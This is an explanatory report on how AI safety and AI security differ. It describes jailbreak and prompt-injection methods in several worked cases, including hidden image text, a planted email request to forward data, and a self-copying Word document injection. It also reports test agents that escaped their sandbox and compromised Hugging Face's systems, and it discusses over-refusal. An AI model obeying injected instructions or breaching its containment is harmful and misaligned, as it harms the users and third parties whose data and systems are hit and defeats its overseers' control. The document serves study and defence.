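# AI safety and AI security: whether they are distinct disciplines, and how frontier labs blur them

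## What are jailbreaks and prompt injection, and what defences do they attack?

AI safety is the work of keeping an AI system from causing harm, whether through accident, misuse or its own behaviour. AI security is the work of stopping an adversary from stealing, subverting or abusing an AI system, its data or its powers. Jailbreaks and prompt injections concern both fields. They are attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, against the interests of the person it works for. Both attacks can be written entirely in ordinary language, and both depend on how a model receives text.

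### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by a number. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a likely next one, adds it to the end and repeats. When a person types a question into a chatbot, the software around the model combines the question with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or web pages the software has fetched. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

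OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format, which its gpt-oss models expect, includes an example conversation about the weather, written as a single string. The string starts with a line identifying the model and the date. Next, the developer tells the model to use a friendly tone and lists the functions it may call. Then come the user's question about San Francisco, the model's note that it needs the weather function, the call, and the function's reply that it is sunny and 20 degrees. Marker tokens separate the messages, and each message is labelled with its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The guide ranks the roles in that order when instructions conflict, so a developer outranks a user and tool output comes last.

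OpenAI had put the principle in writing by May 2024, in the first edition of its Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for model behaviour. A blog commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the provision that, by default, the model must treat quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions inside them as information. But the role labels in that edition did not fit this rule well. OpenAI (2024) used the user role both for what end users typed and as "a catch-all" for any other data given to the model, so one label could cover both a person's request and the material that came with it.

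The labels are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model follows them to the extent that training has taught it to. There is no equivalent of an operating system's permission check, where separate code looks up who is making a request before anything happens.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much a model relies on role labels to tell whose words it is reading. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning passages received an average score of 85% for the reasoning role. The average was 83%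 with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words. The style of the text outweighed the label, which matters because an attacker controls the style, while the provider's software writes the labels. These figures come from one conversation with one fairly small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others.

### What developers put in the way

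Most accounts start with refusal training. After its initial training on huge quantities of text, a model will continue almost anything, so developers train it further, including to decline certain requests. For instance, they have people rate its answers and make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule should block a request for help with a bomb, but a request for a few jokes at the user's own expense should normally succeed, because politeness is only a default. Training makes a model tend to behave this way but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI concedes that no training process covers all the unusual situations that arise in real use, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently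 in a new situation. Models can also decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts that began in 2022, mentions users who fear tripping a safety filter by asking how to "kill" all the Apache processes on a server, which is a routine question about web software.

A system prompt is easier and quicker to change. An application's developer writes plain-language instructions on what the model should do and avoid, and the software places them ahead of every conversation. Many restrictions in chat products exist only in this form. According to Willison, when OpenAI connected ChatGPT to its image generator DALL-E 3, the rules on which images the system could produce were largely written instructions like these. Such instructions sit in the same token sequence as everything an attacker types, so they work only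 if the model gives them more weight than the attacker's text.

A safeguard classifier is a separate model, usually smaller than the main one, that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its version Constitutional Classifiers and explains how they work in a paper that Willison quotes. Anthropic's researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, use it to generate synthetic examples of each, and train the classifier on those examples. The output classifier rescores the answer at every new token, so it can stop a reply mid-sentence. Anthropic can adapt the classifier to a new threat by changing the list and retraining, without changing the main model. A person who wants forbidden material has to get past both the model's refusal and the classifier with the same attempt. But the classifier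 is also trained on examples, so all of these defences are soft boundaries. They hold with some probability, whereas a hard boundary in ordinary software fails only through a bug or a false assumption.

### Who attacks whom

Suppose a school sets up an AI mathematics tutor and instructs it never to give the final answer to a homework problem. A pupil asks for a story in which a wizard reads the answer from a scroll, and the tutor writes it, including the answer. This is a very mild jailbreak. The user (the pupil) gets what he wanted by defeating the policy of the developer (the school), and no third party is involved.

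Prompt injection requires a third party other than the user and the model. In October 2023 Riley Goodside, whose experiments had first drawn wide attention to the problem, showed GPT-4 what appeared to be a blank white square and asked what it said. The square contained instructions too faint for a person to notice. GPT-4 replied that it did not know, and added that a cosmetics chain was holding a 10% off sale. Goodside both made the picture and asked the question, but in ordinary use these would be different people, and the picture's maker would have used the user's assistant to advertise to them. OpenAI has no policy against a model mentioning a sale, so the fault is that the model followed the instructions of the picture's maker instead of the user's.

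Prompt injection can happen even without an attacker. Willison once found that a chatbot built on his own software's documentation had answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a snack-loving gerbil. The release notes contained a sample command telling a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. The search step had retrieved that passage as the closest match to the question, and the model followed the command.

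A defence against jailbreaks has to judge what someone is asking for, whereas a defence against prompt injection has to establish who authorised the request. A safeguard classifier looks for forbidden content, so it can miss an injected instruction that contains none. In Willison's standard example, an assistant that reads its owner's email receives a message asking it to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The request would be ordinary if the owner had sent it, but here it would let a stranger steal the figures. A filter trained on known jailbreaks would let the message through.

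A single attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that replied to anyone who mentioned remote work. Strangers soon found that they could give it instructions in their tweets. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes one tweet that made the bot reveal its own instructions and another that made it threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. These were prompt injections because strangers' tweets overrode the startup's instructions. Developers now train chat models to refuse to make such threats, so against one of those models the second tweet would also have had to work as a jailbreak. A jailbreak can also work by injection. If a restriction exists only in the system prompt, a user can sometimes bypass it by getting his own text to override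 the developer's.

### Where the terms come from

On 11 September 2022, Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a sentence into French, instead obeyed an instruction inside the sentence and printed a taunt. The next day, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that build a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it. A hostile visitor can type text that the database then runs as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

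Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots and still followed instructions placed in the data. Four days after coining the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

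In those early examples, the user typed the hostile text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker plants in a web page, email or document for a model to retrieve later. The paper demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built for the study. It also traces the term "jailbreaking" to the period shortly after ChatGPT's release, when users reported that they could get around its filtering, typically by inventing a scenario in which the bot had no restrictions.

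People soon used the two terms interchangeably, and in March 2024 Willison published a post insisting that they differ. He defined jailbreaking as subverting the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as attacking an application by combining untrusted text with the developer's trusted text. He wrote that an attack that doesn't combine the two is not prompt injection. He won some converts, including Sander Schulhoff, who wrote on the teaching site Learn Prompting that an online exchange involving Willison, Goodside and Greshake had persuaded him that his earlier understanding was wrong.

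Usage has not settled, however. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the vendor Pillar Security, says that OWASP's 2025 ranking of risks in language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Security teams rely on both lists. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text impersonates a higher-ranking role. Willison's own test gives odd results in some cases. The pupil's wizard story would be an injection, because the pupil's words and the school's instructions were combined in one prompt. Sorting the attacks by who attacks whom avoids this problem and makes clear that the user is the adversary in a jailbreak and the victim in an injection.

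### Why agents raise the stakes

How much damage an injection does depends on what the model is connected to. A hijacked translation service might print a poem about pirates. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a browser, a mail account or a command line, so an injection could make it send emails or run commands. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model with tools process untrusted text to running a stranger's code. They warned in 2023 that an assistant able to read and send email could spread an injection from one mailbox to the next.

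Something close to that had happened by July 2026. Willison reports that the researcher Håkon Måløy had found a way to make hidden instructions in a Word document copy themselves, through Microsoft's Copilot assistant, into new documents that people drafted from it, and from those into others. Microsoft had 144 days' notice and still had no fix that covered the whole class of attack. In the same month, Ayush Paul showed that a hostile website could get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had built its page-fetching tool with rules against this kind of leak, but Paul found a gap in them, which Anthropic has since closed. In both cases the user had asked for something ordinary, and the answer could look fine even though the attack had worked.

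The consequences of jailbreaking have also changed. In 2024 Willison thought the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he knew of no real crime that had depended on one. In June 2026 the US government responded to one reported jailbreak with an export-control order, and Willison documented at the time that Anthropic had to switch off two of its models for every customer.

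OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in October 2025, though Willison also reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in a test Anthropic commissioned in 2026. Developers mostly counter jailbreaks and prompt injection with defences that work most of the time, while security engineers want properties that hold on every run, whatever an attacker tries. This difference raises the questions of whether AI safety and AI security are distinct disciplines and whether engineering can stop either attack completely.

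## Are AI safety and AI security different disciplines?

Airlines keep safety and security separate. Some people set standards for aircraft and flight procedures to prevent accidents, while others screen passengers and reinforce cockpit doors to prevent deliberate attacks. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes this split and a similar one in nuclear power, where diplomats negotiated the two subjects separately. The line is harder to draw for language models. A model can do harm by mistake, because a stranger tricked it, or because its own user asked it to, and a single weakness in the model may cause all three kinds of harm.

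There are three main ways to distinguish AI safety from AI security. Under the cause test, accidental harm is a safety problem and harm intended by an adversary is a security problem. Under the direction test, safety covers harm the system does to the world around it, and security covers harm outsiders do to the system. Qi and colleagues describe the two fields' objectives this way. Under the rule test, the category depends on whose rule is broken. It is a safety problem if a model breaks its developer's policy by writing something the developer has forbidden. It is a security problem if the model violates an owner's authority over data and actions, for example by handing over their files or spending their money without permission. This test builds on the difference between a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

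### The case for two disciplines

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use the cause test to argue for separating the two. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit, so a problem without an adversary can only be a safety problem.

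They illustrate this with an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message, m, over a noisy line that may garble it. She runs the message through a public formula called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) and sends the short result, S = CRC(m), along with it. Bob runs the same formula on the message he receives and compares the result with S. If noise has changed the message, the two results almost certainly differ, and Bob knows not to trust the message.

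Now suppose that an attacker, Eve, wants Bob to believe a message she wrote. Everyone knows the checksum formula, so Eve computes the right checksum for her message and sends both, and Bob's check passes. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), computed from the message m and a secret key k that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still write any message, but without k she can't compute the code for it.

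Noise and Eve can both leave Bob with a message that Alice didn't send. Error-detecting codes deal with noise, but dealing with Eve takes cryptography. Lin and colleagues think the methods of AI safety and AI security divide in the same way. They class training on human values, testing in unusual conditions and emergency shutdown as safety methods, and access control, protection of training data and defence against hostile inputs as security methods.

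The analogy proves less than it seems to. A message authentication code also catches noise, since a garbled message won't match its code, so Alice could use the security tool for both jobs. AI safety and security tools overlap too. Lin and colleagues list content filters as a safety mechanism and defence against jailbreaks as a security task, but a safeguard classifier is a content filter that developers build largely to stop jailbreaks. A language model also has nothing that corresponds to the key k, since the role labels in its input are just more tokens.

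Lin and colleagues are more convincing when they describe systems that have one property without the other. A self-driving car may drive well in normal conditions even though a hacker could take over its controls. A medical system may guard patients' records perfectly and still give biased diagnoses, which better security wouldn't fix. These examples are good evidence that safety and security are different properties, but weaker evidence that they need different disciplines. Lin and colleagues themselves end by calling for joint risk management by mixed teams.

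The division by intent is much older than AI. Safety engineers traditionally dealt with losses caused by faulty parts and well-meaning people, and security engineers with losses caused by hostile people. The two groups worked separately and developed different vocabularies. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Security engineers look for much the same thing but call it a vulnerability.

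Some safety engineers now reject the division, and they often cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The centrifuges broke because the control system had false information about their speed and ordered them to go faster when they were already at their maximum. The worm was designed to cause this, but a broken sensor could have caused it by accident, and a mechanical limit on the spin rate would have protected the machines in either case. These engineers would start with the unacceptable losses, work out which states of the system lead to them, and design the system to prevent those states. They consider the adversary only at the end, as one more way for false information to reach the controls.

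Part of this carries over to AI agents. A payment system that requires a person's approval for any transfer above a fixed sum limits the damage whether the agent is confused or hijacked. But while a machine can measure "too fast", it has no gauge for whether a chemistry question comes from a student or a poisoner. In that case, whether an answer is good or harmful depends mostly on the asker's intent.

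### Six cases

The table shows how the tests apply to six kinds of failure. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

| Case | Cause | Direction of harm | Whose rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives an honest user wrong medical advice | Accident: safety | System to user: safety | The developer's standard of accuracy: safety |
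| A user talks a model into helping with a weapon | Adversary: security | System to the public: safety | The developer's policy: safety |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send its user's mail to a stranger | Adversary: security | Outsider to system, then system to user: both | The user's authority over the mail: security |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Adversary: security | Outsider to system: security | The developer's authority over the weights: security |
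| An attacker plants false examples in training data | Adversary: security | Outsider to system, then system to users: both | Depends on whose data the attacker changes |
| An agent under test enters outside systems, with no human attacker | Accident: safety | Safety for the developer, security for the victim | The victim's authority over its systems: security |

All three tests give the same answer only for the medical advice and the stolen weights. These are the least interesting cases for a developer deciding which team should handle a problem, because nobody would have sent either to the wrong team.

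The tests conflict most clearly when a model helps a user with a weapon. Lin and colleagues count this as security, because the user deliberately bypasses the model's safeguards. But the people at risk are members of the public, and the user hasn't taken anyone else's property. Qi and colleagues discuss a well-known example, in which a jailbroken model answers a question about building a bomb. Critics of jailbreak research say that such answers are too naive to be useful in practice, so nothing dangerous has happened. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical part of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure even if the bomb would never work. On this reading, the user has harmed the system.

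One advantage of their argument is that researchers can study attacks on guardrails now, while models' answers do little damage, and so prepare for models whose answers will do more. But it also makes "security" very broad. If every rule a developer writes counts as a component to protect, a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to tell a rude joke has committed a security breach. The rule test avoids this result, but it leaves help with weapons, which may be the most dangerous item in the table, outside security.

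In the case of the hijacked agent, the direction of harm depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system includes the mailbox, an outsider has harmed it, but if the system is only the model, the model has harmed its user. Qi and colleagues deal with this by describing a chain in which an attacker first compromises the system (a security failure) and the system then damages its surroundings (a safety failure). That description is fair, but it leaves open which field should be responsible for breaking the chain.

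The cause test looks clearer here only because the case includes an attacker. Willison's documentation chatbot, which started talking like a gerbil, followed an instruction that nobody had planted. By the cause test that was a safety failure. If someone had planted the instruction, the same behaviour would have been a security failure, though the same repair would fix both. Intent can also be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area where people feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in this way in 2016.

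Poisoned training data is a hard case for the rule test. An attacker who breaks into a developer's dataset and alters it has clearly violated the developer's authority. But developers collect much of their data from the public web, and someone who posts falsehoods on his own website, hoping a developer will collect them, has changed only what belongs to him. Qi and colleagues treat poisoning as a security problem because it attacks the system's integrity, meaning its freedom from unauthorised manipulation. That seems right in both cases, which suggests that a test based on ownership is too narrow to define the field by itself.

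### The Hugging Face incident

The incident in the last row of the table happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past those controls and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had entered environments belonging to other third parties.

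No human attacker was behind the incident. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", without malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account published by Hugging Face, the victim, also told Fortune that the agent wasn't trying to break things.

OpenAI's classification of the event changed over the following weeks. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July under "Security" and called it a security incident. By 26 August, the company was also describing the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue the aims people intend for it, is a branch of AI safety. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the event was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's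 technical report sets out remedies for both. The company plans to harden its research network and centralise incident response, which are standard security measures, and also to monitor the models' written reasoning and change how it trains and audits them.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, treated the incident mainly as a question about behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) call it a "hacking incident" in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they spent their six days at OpenAI trying to understand how the agents reasoned and worked together. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to establish, among other things, whether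 particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The first of these questions would not arise in an ordinary break-in, because there would be no training runs to inspect.

METR made its own judgements, but OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned the investigation and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says the behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months before the incident. METR could therefore describe what the agents did that week, but could explain much less about how they came to behave that way.

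This is a hard case for Lin and colleagues. Their definitions make it a safety failure, because they put misaligned objectives under safety and list only people as adversaries, such as criminals, hostile states and malicious insiders. But the reason for separating the fields was that accidents and adversaries call for different tools. Noise on a telephone line doesn't adapt to get past a checksum, whereas these agents found ways past their barriers. To the engineers who maintained those barriers, the agents must have looked much more like an adversary than like noise. The cause was accidental in that nobody wished Hugging Face harm, but the defence had to be the kind that people build against an opponent.

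Lin and colleagues could reply that a misaligned agent counts as an adversary. That would make the problems and tools match again, but it would move a large part of AI safety into AI security, including much of the work on keeping powerful systems under control. The two fields would then differ mainly in how capable the misbehaving system is.

### The case for joining them

Qi and colleagues want to keep safety and security as two objectives rather than merge the vocabularies, because people who have only one word tend to forget half of the work. Their clearest precedent is medical devices. American regulators already required manufacturers to manage risk, but that safety rule had not been enough to make them think about attackers, so in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity. Congress followed with legislation in 2022.

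Qi and colleagues find the same blind spot in AI. A US National Science Foundation programme for safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries, while the Defense Department's research agency funded defences against deception separately. Qi and colleagues also counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models, and none of the five referred to the security of AI. A word count is a crude measure, because a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security".

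The misunderstanding can also arise between countries. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security (*anquan* in Chinese, *bezopasnost* in Russian). Qi and colleagues worry that governments could sign an agreement on "AI safety" and later discover that they meant different things by it.

Engineers of older systems reached a similar view. In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield use the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe" and argue that anyone who engineers computer-based safety systems has to deal explicitly with cyber threats. If an attacker can switch off a fail-safe, nobody should count on it in an accident. Lin and colleagues agree, and add that security also depends on safety, because a model with a predictable bias gives an attacker something to exploit. They also warn that a fix in one field can cause problems in the other. Training a model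 hard against hostile inputs may make it less accurate on ordinary ones, and opening it up for inspection may show attackers where it is weak.

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, already combines the two fields in practice. *Security methods, safety goals* (Leal, 2025) describes it as a security method used to achieve safety outcomes. Testers start with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. They run many attacks of known kinds and send the results to people who fix the flaws, much as they would for any other software. But the harm they hope to prevent may be harassment, fraud or instructions for self-harm, and the victims are people outside the system. Leal wants testers to judge success by how much expected harm they remove, because the worst attacks may still work even when fewer attacks succeed.

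He has run such tests himself. In one, he and his colleagues set up 24 recent models as business chatbots with identical guardrails and exploited every one, with attack success rates from a few per cent to well over 60%. He wrote this in a trade publication and doesn't name the models, so the figures can't support much beyond his general point that attackers' methods belong in any serious test. Leal is inclined to think that security is merely a part of safety, but that point doesn't show it. A thief who copies a model and never uses it has harmed nobody outside the company, but the company will still want its security team to stop him.

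### Complaints about both words

So far this report has used "safety" as AI developers usually do. Khlaaf and West (2025) object to that usage in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accusing AI developers and safety organisations of "safety revisionism": borrowing the terms of safety engineering without the methods that gave those terms their authority.

In engineering, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, so someone first has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and West trace this practice to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a risk people already accept in everyday life. He thought engineers could calculate risks, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide which ones to accept. Engineers then turn such decisions into requirements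 for particular components. The strictest of four standard levels allows a protective function to fail at most once in 10,000 times it's needed, while the loosest allows up to one failure in ten.

A safety case then has to show that the system meets the requirement. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and West say that AI labs have reversed this order. Google DeepMind, they say, uses a safety case to help set a target, though a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target somebody has already justified. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs.

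Khlaaf and West write mainly about military uses, where it is particularly dangerous for a familiar term to suggest assurance that nobody has provided. AI developers have a partial defence, because a safety case needs a defined use and setting. A general chatbot has millions of uses, so they could hardly have adopted the old methods unchanged. Khlaaf and West would reply that nobody can assess "general" safety at all, and that a developer who can't specify the use can't claim the system is safe for it. They allow that tests of dangerous capabilities can be constructive, but they don't accept broad worries about misuse as hazards in the engineer's sense. By their standard, the weapons case in the table would fall outside safety engineering, and the rule test already puts it outside security.

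"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to attack and defend other software, or protecting labs so that a rival state can't steal their models. Some researchers who were studying attacks on machine learning before ChatGPT appeared complain that safety advocates took little interest in their work for years, and now mostly use "security" to mean keeping model weights away from China. The researchers worry that prompt injection, poisoning and malicious models on public sites will get less attention as a result, since securing a lab's servers does not protect a hospital whose AI assistant obeys instructions on a hostile web page.

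This complaint rests on impressions from inside the field, not on figures for money or staff. There are also good reasons to fear theft, since a thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines can avoid the safeguard classifiers, account bans and all other protections the developer kept outside the model. But it's fair to object when "AI security" comes to mean only protection against theft, especially because that narrower meaning draws attention to the labs and away from harm to their customers.

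In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Leal describes it, narrowed its focus to threats such as bioweapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Those are largely things that criminals might do with AI, so by the direction test much of the institute's "security" work is safety work. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, objects that this scope leaves out systems that malfunction without anyone misusing them. The group compares this to worrying about who flies a plane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. The medical regulations had a different gap, since their use of "safety" left out attackers.

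### What the choice changes

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will help with a weapon. If managers treat this as a safety question, they may collect the kinds of requests people really make and measure how often the model helps. If they treat it as a security question, they will tell testers how the defences work and let them keep changing their approach until something gets through. The two tests can give very different results. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that cause it.

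The gentler test is still useful. Qi and colleagues note that guardrails that fail under attack still reduce the harm ordinary users encounter by accident. A company that considers only determined attackers may reject a cheap measure because a clever person can bypass it, even though most of its customers would never try.

The label also tends to determine who gets the job. Safety work often needs people who understand how a system affects society, such as how patients act on advice or which groups bear the errors. Security work needs people who are used to thinking like an attacker. Leal warns that when a company files a problem under security, the security department will measure breaches, and nobody may be watching for biased treatment or deceptive persuasion, which don't look like breaches. If the company files it under safety and forgets the attacker, its documentation may be excellent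 while the chatbot fails against the first competent jailbreak. OpenAI's remedies after July needed both kinds of specialist, because network engineers can close the routes the agents used but can't explain why training produced agents that looked for such routes.

Labeling work as safety or security can also affect how freely people share what they learn. Qi and colleagues write that during nuclear cooperation, the United States found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because details of security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Similarly, a lab that finds a cause of bad medical advice can help everybody by publishing it at once, but a lab that finds a new way to hijack agents has a reason to wait, since attackers could use the finding.

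Responsibility is harder to assign when there is an attacker. Qi and colleagues consider how American courts might treat a company whose model contributes to an injury. If the company had no guardrails, a court could well find it liable. If it had followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the guardrails, the user's act might sever the company's legal link to the harm. Since the industry has no settled best practice against such attacks, the company could also argue that nobody can say what it should have done. Qi and colleagues stress that this law is still developing. A prompt injection would complicate the company's defense, because the user is then the injured party and may only have asked for a summary of a web page.

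No outsider caused the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models got past OpenAI's controls during a test the company had set up. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

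## What does it mean for a protection to hold always, and what does a refusal rate measure?

The department that takes on a problem has to decide what would count as solving it. Showing that a property holds on every run requires a different kind of evidence from showing that a model behaved well in most tests, and more test results don't prove that the property always holds.

### A property of every run

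Suppose a school's website lets a parent type in a surname to see that pupil's timetable. If the program pastes the surname into a line of SQL, the language programs use to give commands to most databases, the site is open to SQL injection. The database engine parses the whole line to work out which parts are commands and which are values, and it may treat something the visitor typed as a command.

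In a parameterised query, the program first sends the line with a gap in place of the surname. Parsing this line fixes what the engine will do, which is to find the rows of one table in which one column equals whatever fills the gap. The engine takes the surname only after this, and compares it with the stored names without ever parsing it as a command. If a visitor types a command, the engine looks for the timetable of a pupil with that text as a surname and finds no such pupil.

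The programmer didn't have to guess what hostile visitors might type. The protection relies on an invariant, a property that holds on every possible run of a system under stated assumptions. Here the invariant is that the parser receives only text the programmer wrote.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, showed how to prove that a property always holds in a program that runs several processes at once. The steps of these processes can interleave in too many orders to test them all. His method checks that the property is true at the start, and that any step taken from a state where it is true leaves it true. If both checks pass, the property stays true however long the program runs and whatever order the steps occur in.

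His example has a producer, which puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer, which takes them out. The claim is that n, the number of messages in the buffer, never goes below 0 or above b. This holds at the start, when n is 0. The producer adds a message only after checking that there is room, and the consumer removes one only after checking that there is one to remove. The other process may act between the check and the action, but this does no harm. If the consumer removes a message after the producer has seen a free place, there is one more free place, so the producer can still add its message. Likewise, if the producer adds a message after the consumer has seen one, the consumer can still remove one.

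The proof applies only when its assumptions hold. Lamport assumes that reading or setting one of the shared counters is a single step that nothing can interrupt, and that there is only one producer. With two producers, both could see the last free place and both fill it, and the buffer would overflow.

The school's website passes the same two checks. Before the first request, the parser has received nothing. Each request then gives it a line the programmer wrote and sends the visitor's text elsewhere. This holds only if every query on the site uses parameters and the engine has no bug that lets the visitor's text reach the parser. It also doesn't prevent other failures, such as the site using a correct parameterised query to show a child's timetable to a stranger.

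People who verify programs use the word "safety" in almost the opposite way to the slogan that safety is about what usually happens and security about what always happens. Lamport called a statement that something will not happen a "safety" property, and a statement that something must happen a "liveness" property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalised the idea of a bad thing that never happens. A property P is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates P, there is a number i such that every run with the same first i states as σ also violates P. This means that the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

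Many ordinary security rules are safety properties in this sense. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A program that breaks this rule does so at the moment it writes, so a guard that has tracked the program's reads can block the write.

Liveness matters too. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A producer that never sends a message keeps the buffer from overflowing, just as a chatbot that refuses every request never helps anyone build a weapon. Over-refusal is a liveness failure, and it can't be detected from a refusal rate alone.

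### Anderson's three conditions

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It worried that a user with a legitimate account could write programs to take over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program acting for a user tries to access a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a table of what that user may do. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might try to access, and the entries are permissions such as "read" or "execute".

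Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

- it must always be invoked, so that no program can reach anything without a check;
- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates the last condition with being capable of proof. If nobody can establish that the checker works in all cases, nobody can be sure that the other two conditions hold.

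He applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But when a program needed a service such as input or output, the operating system did the work for it, and the hardware suspended the check for most of that work, so the machine failed the first condition. The operating system itself did not qualify as a monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

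A model's trained refusal does poorly by the same standard. Every request passes through the model, so refusal arguably meets the first condition. It fails the second because the attacker's text is part of the input the model uses to decide whether to refuse. On size, even gpt-oss-20b, the fairly small model on which Ye and colleagues tested role labels, has about 20 billion learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from them that the model will behave well. Refusal is still useful, but it is a poor candidate for the part of a system on which everything else depends.

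A reference monitor has limits too. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, that guards and locks protect the machine, and that the hardware works. The monitor also enforces whatever is in the table, so if the table permits an email assistant to send mail, the monitor will let it send mail whether its owner or a stranger prompted it to.

### Comparing two runs

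That last problem requires a property about influence, and *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

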